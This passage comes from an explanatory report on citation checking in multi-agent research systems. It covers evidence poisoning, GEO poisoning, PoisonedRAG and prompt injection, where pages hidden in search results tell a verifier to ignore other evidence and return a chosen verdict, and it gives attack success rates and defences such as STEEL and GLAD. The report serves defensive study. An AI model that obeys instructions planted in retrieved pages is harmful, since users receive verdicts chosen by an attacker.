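The tracing results give a rough idea of how many errors such a check would miss. The published counts for AI-Q imply 236 errors, of which 36 (15%) began before the orchestrator. Even a perfect check of the final report against the orchestrator's inputs would have missed those 36. In MS-Agent, it would have missed the 47.4% of errors that began with the reporter.

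A check against notes can also flag claims that the source supports. AI-Q's orchestrator cited a Japanese study on food safety for a sentence that included two points not found in any of the orchestrator's inputs. The study itself contained some of that material, which the orchestrator's model may have known from training. The citation therefore needed to be checked against the study instead of the notes.

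The final verdict should therefore rest on the cited page. Hirsch and colleagues took the pages from each system's logs instead of downloading them again, which avoids paywalls and later edits. A pipeline can do the same if it saves every page it retrieves and labels each claim with the identifier of the page it cites. To reduce what it calls the "game of telephone", Anthropic recommends a related design in which agents save their work to files and pass the lead agent only a reference. If an agent saves only a summary, the verifier still needs the page behind it.

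Instructions and templates for the messages between agents can also protect details. In Zeng's experiment, telling the strong model to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word preserved all the facts over six handoffs. With the weak model, the share of facts preserved fell by 4.7 percentage points after the first handoff when messages followed a fixed template, compared with 21.8 for free prose. A template with a required field for the source might also protect citations, but Zeng didn't test this.

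Checking the report's final sentences against their pages, and tracing back only the ones that fail, takes less work than checking every intermediate summary, because much of the text in those summaries never reaches the report. Checking summaries does catch errors before other agents build on them, so it makes sense for an agent that makes mistakes in most of its sentences, like AI-Q's researcher. A developer can also bypass that agent's notes, as the raw-snippet version did.

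### Deployed systems with a separate citation check

Citation checks differ greatly in what the checker receives and what it can change, according to the developers who built them.

In the system that Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent gathers findings from the other agents and writes a report. A separate CitationAgent then receives the report and the documents, and finds where citations belong. Because it has the documents, it can look beyond the other agents' findings. Anthropic describes its job as attaching sources to claims, but doesn't explain what happens when no document supports a claim.

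NVIDIA checks citations with an ordinary program instead of an agent. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the program compares the citations in every AI-Q report with the sources the system retrieved, removes unverifiable or unsafe URLs, and records each decision. It runs after the orchestrator has finished the report, according to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*. This should catch invented URLs, but neither page describes a check of whether the sources support the claims. The Space Force claim would pass, because the articles it cited were real and the system had retrieved them.

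*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for answering scientific questions in which the same model writes and checks the answer. The model receives retrieved passages of about 250 words rather than another agent's summary of them. It revises its draft, then looks for claims that need a citation and adds one from those passages. This avoids errors from summarizing, but the model still has to catch its own misreadings.

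The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Critique, in which one model researches and drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* identifies the first model as OpenAI's GPT and the second as Anthropic's Claude. The reviewer has to make sure that every key claim has a reliable source and a precise citation. The Researcher post doesn't specify whether the reviewer receives the full text of those sources or only the draft.

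| System | Checker | Text available to the checker | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research | Separate agent | Report and documents | Adds citations |
| NVIDIA's AI-Q | Ordinary program | Report and retrieved sources | Removes addresses |
| OpenScholar | The model that wrote the answer | Draft and retrieved passages | Adds missing citations |
| Microsoft's Critique | Model from another company | Draft report, perhaps more | Revises the report |

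### Whether adding a checker helps

Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. That test evaluated the whole system, and the company published no test comparing the system with and without the CitationAgent.

Microsoft did compare its system with and without a reviewer, running each of 100 research tasks from the DRACO benchmark five times with GPT-5.2 as the judge. gauravanand reports that Critique raised scores for factual accuracy by 2.58 points, presentation by 3.04, and breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33. Citation quality also improved significantly, but the text gives no figure for it.

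These gains can't be credited to the separate reviewing role alone, because Critique added a second model and an extra round of revision at the same time. A fairer test would give the original model the same extra round to review and revise its own draft. The judge also came from the same company as the model that wrote the drafts, and Microsoft was evaluating its own product.

*VeriCite* (2025) reports a cleaner test on a smaller system, removing the entailment check from its pipeline while keeping the same model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The answers stayed about as correct, but citation quality dropped sharply, and by more than when other parts of the pipeline were removed. The model answered questions from retrieved passages, so the experiment supports checking citations against source text but doesn't measure how well a checker handles errors passed on by other agents.

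## When the retrieved evidence is false or planted

Even a perfect support check shows only that a claim matches its source. Suppose a shop that sells balance insoles publishes a page about a made-up trial in which its insoles cut falls by 40%. If an agent writes "Balance insoles cut falls by 40%" and cites the page, the sentence will pass an existence check and a support check, because the page is real and contains that claim. A retraction lookup won't catch the false claim either, since nobody has retracted the page.

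### What an adversary controls

An honest error, such as a clerk mixing up two groups' results, involves no adversary. Such errors are usually unrelated across sources, so a second trial will often expose them.

Someone who writes a low-quality page controls only that page and usually wants visitors or sales. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, took 8,933 top-ranked search results for typical user questions and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Searching changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment, though some of the changes may have been improvements.

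Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI search tools will find and cite them. The writers control the wording and number of their pages, but not the search engine's ranking. Ordinary businesses use GEO to promote accurate pages. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of GEO to promote false claims "GEO poisoning."

Evidence poisoning means placing false or manipulative documents where a retriever will find them. The most direct method is to add documents to the collection that the retriever searches. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites an estimate that tampering with widely used web collections can cost less than $60. It also cites tests of the PoisonedRAG attack, in which five planted passages per question made a GPT-4-based system give the attacker's chosen answer 90–99% of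 the time. A planted document has no effect until the retriever returns it, and *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of the retrieval step as a separate threat.

An adversary can also put instructions for the verifier in a page, such as to ignore all other evidence and return a particular verdict. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the page as one sequence of text. An entailment classifier doesn't follow instructions, so it is less vulnerable to this attack, but false statements can still mislead it.

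### One unreliable page in the search results

Dong and colleagues tested how agents handle a single bad page. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: false information, hidden instructions, biased content, advertising and harmful advice. Each case paired a harmless question with an unreliable page written by a language model. The first time the agent searched, the software returned five real results and added the unreliable page at the end. If the agent searched again, it received only real results. They counted a run as a failure if the final answer had the bad outcome the case was designed to produce.

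The team tested 17 models in up to three agent designs. The table gives the failure rates for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Agent design | All five risks | False information | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact question | 90.5% | 96.7% | 88.9% |
| Up to three searches, chosen by the model | 77.8% | 90.6% | 79.4% |
| Deep research, with up to three rounds of searching | 57.4% | 77.2% | 9.4% |

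The first figure, 90.5%, was the highest for any combination of model and design. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, which failed in 4.6% of runs. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than those that don't. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it never followed a hidden instruction but remained vulnerable to other risks.

Searching more also helped. GPT-4.1-mini failed 74% of the time when it could stop before using all nine searches, and 37% of the time when it had to use all nine. But the bad page appeared only in the first search, so the other eight diluted it with real results. An adversary with many pages could reduce that benefit.

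These rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if its page had already misled Qwen3-8B, so the test favors pages that work. They also made the test easier for agents by adding only one page, putting it last and not asking the model that wrote it to be persuasive. They ran the main tests in September and November 2025, so the results don't cover models released in 2026.

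A user would have trouble noticing the failures. For agents that chose their own searches, a language model rated the answers' apparent helpfulness at 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

### Replacing one, two or all three sources

GPE, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, varies the share of planted evidence while keeping the claim the same. People labelled its 638 claims as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. For each claim, the verifier received three documents, of which none, one, two or all three were planted. The team tested four verification methods with each of two models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

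The table gives the average accuracy of the eight combinations, calculated from the published results. The average was only 51% even with no planted documents, because a verdict of "mostly true" counts as wrong if the correct label is "true".

| Type of planted document | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real document with key facts changed | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Invented document arguing for the opposite verdict | 32% | 28% | 12% |
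| Invented passage written to persuade a language model | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Document with instructions to the verifier | 41% | 33% | 15% |

Real documents with changed facts did the most damage on average. They keep the original's style and apparent source but change a detail such as a dose, a date or a name. Some verdicts were correct even when all three documents were planted, partly because models can draw on what they learned in training.

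RAFTS, one of the methods, builds arguments for and against a claim before judging it. With GPT-5.4, a single altered document cut its accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%. Its score on a measure that gives partial credit for nearby labels fell less, from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100, which means many of the wrong verdicts were close to the correct label. Arguing both sides may have given the one altered document as much weight as the two real ones.

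Splitting a claim into parts and checking each one didn't solve the problem. SAFE, which does this, fell from 49.2% to 16.8% with GPT-5.4 when one document was altered. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on two fact-checkers that split claims. Splitting gave some protection against the PoisonedRAG attack. With the largest amount of planted text in the main test, PoisonedRAG reversed 42% and 45% of the two systems' verdicts, compared with 57% for a system that doesn't split claims. But the paper's own attack, designed for fact-checkers that split claims, had success rates 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's.

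He et al. also found that a fact-checker's published explanations can make it easier to attack. But reviewers need those explanations to check its verdicts, so hiding them would make ordinary mistakes harder to find.

### Checking who published a page

One defence is to give more weight to sources with a good reputation. If a program identifies the insole page as belonging to a shop, it can require a better source before the agent repeats the claim.

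Dong and colleagues tested a related defence, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged the reliability of each search result and removed bad ones before the agent received them. This filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the pages it caught were not well disguised, so it would probably catch fewer from a careful adversary. Warning the agent that some pages might be unreliable had little effect. GPT-4.1-mini could identify many bad pages when that was its only task, but it often relied on them when answering a question, which is a reason to assess sources in a separate step.

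A reputable website can host unreliable pages. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page on GitHub, a well-known site where anyone can post code. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. Reputable publishers also make honest mistakes, and a strict list of approved sites would exclude many accurate sources that are small or new.

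The altered documents in GPE show why a verifier shouldn't judge a source by its appearance. An altered copy of a health agency's report still looks like the agency's work, and signs of authority can sway a language-model judge. An ordinary program can identify the publisher from the web address and compare any copy with the version on the publisher's site. The verifiers in the GPE tests couldn't make that comparison because they had only the three supplied documents.

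### When agreeing pages copy one origin

A pipeline can also look for other sources that confirm a claim, but this works only if those sources are independent. If three blogs copy the insole figure from the shop's page, the agent has four pages that agree, but they all depend on the same invented trial.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being true before the search, and a page is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the four pages are independent, each multiplies the odds by four:

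odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ÷ 9.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before any search, and each independent page that supports it multiplies the odds by 4. Four independent pages raise the probability to about 97%. If three of the four are copies of the first, they add no evidence, so the odds are only 4 to 9, or about 31%. A verifier that simply counts pages will treat this claim as almost certain when it is probably false, and an adversary can exploit this by publishing more copies.

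A better method groups pages by origin and counts each group once. Pages probably share an origin if they link to the same press release, repeat the same unusual error or use nearly identical wording. GPE's software does part of this by merging records that share a web address and combining different names for the same publisher. Its records for the 638 claims include 11,313 pieces of evidence from 4,120 publishers. But merging by publisher won't reveal that two newspapers rewrote the same press release, so the program also needs to trace where each page got its information.

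The most useful confirmation comes from someone with separate access to the facts. For the insole claim, that could be another research group's trial. An entry in a trial registry would be weaker evidence, since it would show that someone had planned a trial but not that the insoles worked. If every page took the figure from the shop, the verifier should abstain or the agent should attribute the figure to the shop.

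Independence also affects voting. If one of three documents is planted, a majority vote can still be right, but if two are planted, the vote favours the adversary, however carefully the verifier reads each document.

### Separating source text from instructions

A pipeline can defend against instructions hidden in source pages by keeping those pages away from the component that gives the verdict. One model extracts the sentences relevant to the claim from the page. An ordinary program then checks that those sentences appear in the page and puts them in fixed fields. The component that gives the verdict receives only the claim and those fields. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an extracted sentence could still contain an instruction.

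GPE includes a method of this general kind called STEEL, which assesses evidence in several stages. Wang and colleagues say it recognises text that looks like instructions and separates the final decision from the raw documents. The table compares STEEL with a single direct judgment, both using GPT-5.4.

| Method and type of planted document | None | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
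| Direct judgment, instructions | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| STEEL, instructions | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| STEEL, real documents with changed facts | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Hidden instructions in one or two documents had almost no effect on STEEL, but changed facts greatly reduced its accuracy. The extraction step is supposed to pass on information such as doses, so it passes on altered doses too. A developer who tests a verifier only with hidden instructions could therefore greatly overestimate its resistance to planted evidence.

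### Removing documents that don't fit

Qazi and colleagues developed a filter called GLAD, which looks for retrieved sentences that differ from the rest. It starts with the 20 sentences closest to the claim. For each one, it calculates

coherence = average cosine similarity to the other 19 sentences.

GLAD treats a sentence with low coherence as suspicious, because a planted sentence may resemble the claim but contradict the real evidence. It also groups the sentences by vocabulary and treats those far from the largest group as suspicious. It weights the two signals equally, removes the ten most suspicious sentences and passes the other ten on.

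The team tested GLAD on two fact-checking datasets, LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, with two embedding models. Planted sentences made up 7.4% of the training evidence in LIAR-RAW and 3.1% in RAWFC. The team measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate.

| Dataset and embedding model | F1, clean | F1, contaminated | F1, contaminated with GLAD | Planted sentences removed |
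|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% |

On LIAR-RAW, the filter recovered 73–80% of the lost F1. On RAWFC, the loss was small enough that differences between runs could explain much of it. GLAD doesn't need another language model, and it changed F1 by at most 0.012 on clean evidence.

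GLAD always discards ten of the twenty retrieved sentences. Discarding ten at random would remove about half of the planted ones, which makes GLAD's removal rates less impressive. If none of the sentences are planted, GLAD discards ten genuine ones. That did little harm in these tests, but it could matter when a support check depends on a single sentence, such as one reporting that walking didn't reduce falls among people aged 80 and over.

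A more serious limitation is that the planted sentences were only in the verifier's training evidence, while the evidence in the final test was clean. The results therefore show that GLAD can protect a verifier's training, but the experiment didn't test whether it can protect a finished verifier from a planted page. Qazi and colleagues also acknowledge that their adversary didn't know about the filter and that a single model wrote all the planted text.

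GLAD flags outliers as possibly planted, while an older filter, RAGDefender, flags the densest group of documents. RAGDefender's method suits attacks that plant many similar passages, but it removed only 27–38% of the varied planted sentences in this study, far below the 94% detection accuracy its developers had reported. GLAD's method fails if planted copies outnumber real evidence. If most retrieved pages repeat the insole claim, an honest critique will be the outlier, and GLAD may remove it.

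He et al. tested a filter that removes dense clusters. On one fact-checker, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 33.5% to 10.0%, but cut the success rate of their newer attack only from 42.4% to 26.0%. A filter for unnatural wording would have difficulty separating the newer attack's text from real evidence because their scores overlapped heavily.

### Invented references in scholarly indexes

Copying can also undermine existence checks. Once a paper with an invented reference is online, other authors and AI agents can find and repeat the reference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations in submissions to arXiv pass moderation and appear on the site.

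Google Scholar can make an invented work look real. When a reference in an indexed paper matches no document, Google Scholar sometimes creates a record from the reference alone and labels it "citation". This is useful for genuine works that exist only in print, but invented works can get the same kind of record. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent education paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so human error may have created the reference. But the citing papers are of poor quality, and Tay warns that their dates may be wrong.

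When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had cited the paper. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt.

*GhostCite* (2026) describes a similar case. A 2024 computer-security paper cites an article on detecting hardware tampering that appears in Google Scholar only as a citation record. The *GhostCite* researchers found no such article in the major databases or the journal's archives, and the volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal's publications for that year. They suggest the citation may refer to an internal or restricted document, so a language model may not have invented the article.

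Even a large audit can accept such a reference. Zhao and colleagues counted a work as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. That rule prevents false alarms about obscure works, but the paper with 43 citations would probably pass. Their estimate may therefore miss invented references that have spread widely. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a person searches for the work itself and classes the reference as hallucinated if, for example, the search returns only the citing paper.

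According to Tay, two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references that match a work they already hold, so an invented title doesn't get its own record. Loose matching can still attach a faulty reference to a real work. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac of a new citation that turned out to be the corrupted reference to his preprint.

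These cases show that contamination can happen, but not how common it is. Tay notes the lack of good data on how much generative AI has increased the creation of false references, and calls for research on how these references spread through citation networks.

A verifier can reduce the risk now by following CiteAudit's rule against counting other papers' citations as evidence. It should accept a reference only if it finds the work itself or a record from the publisher, a DOI registry or a library that holds a copy. If it finds only citations, it should abstain, and a person should check the journal's contents for the stated volume and pages.
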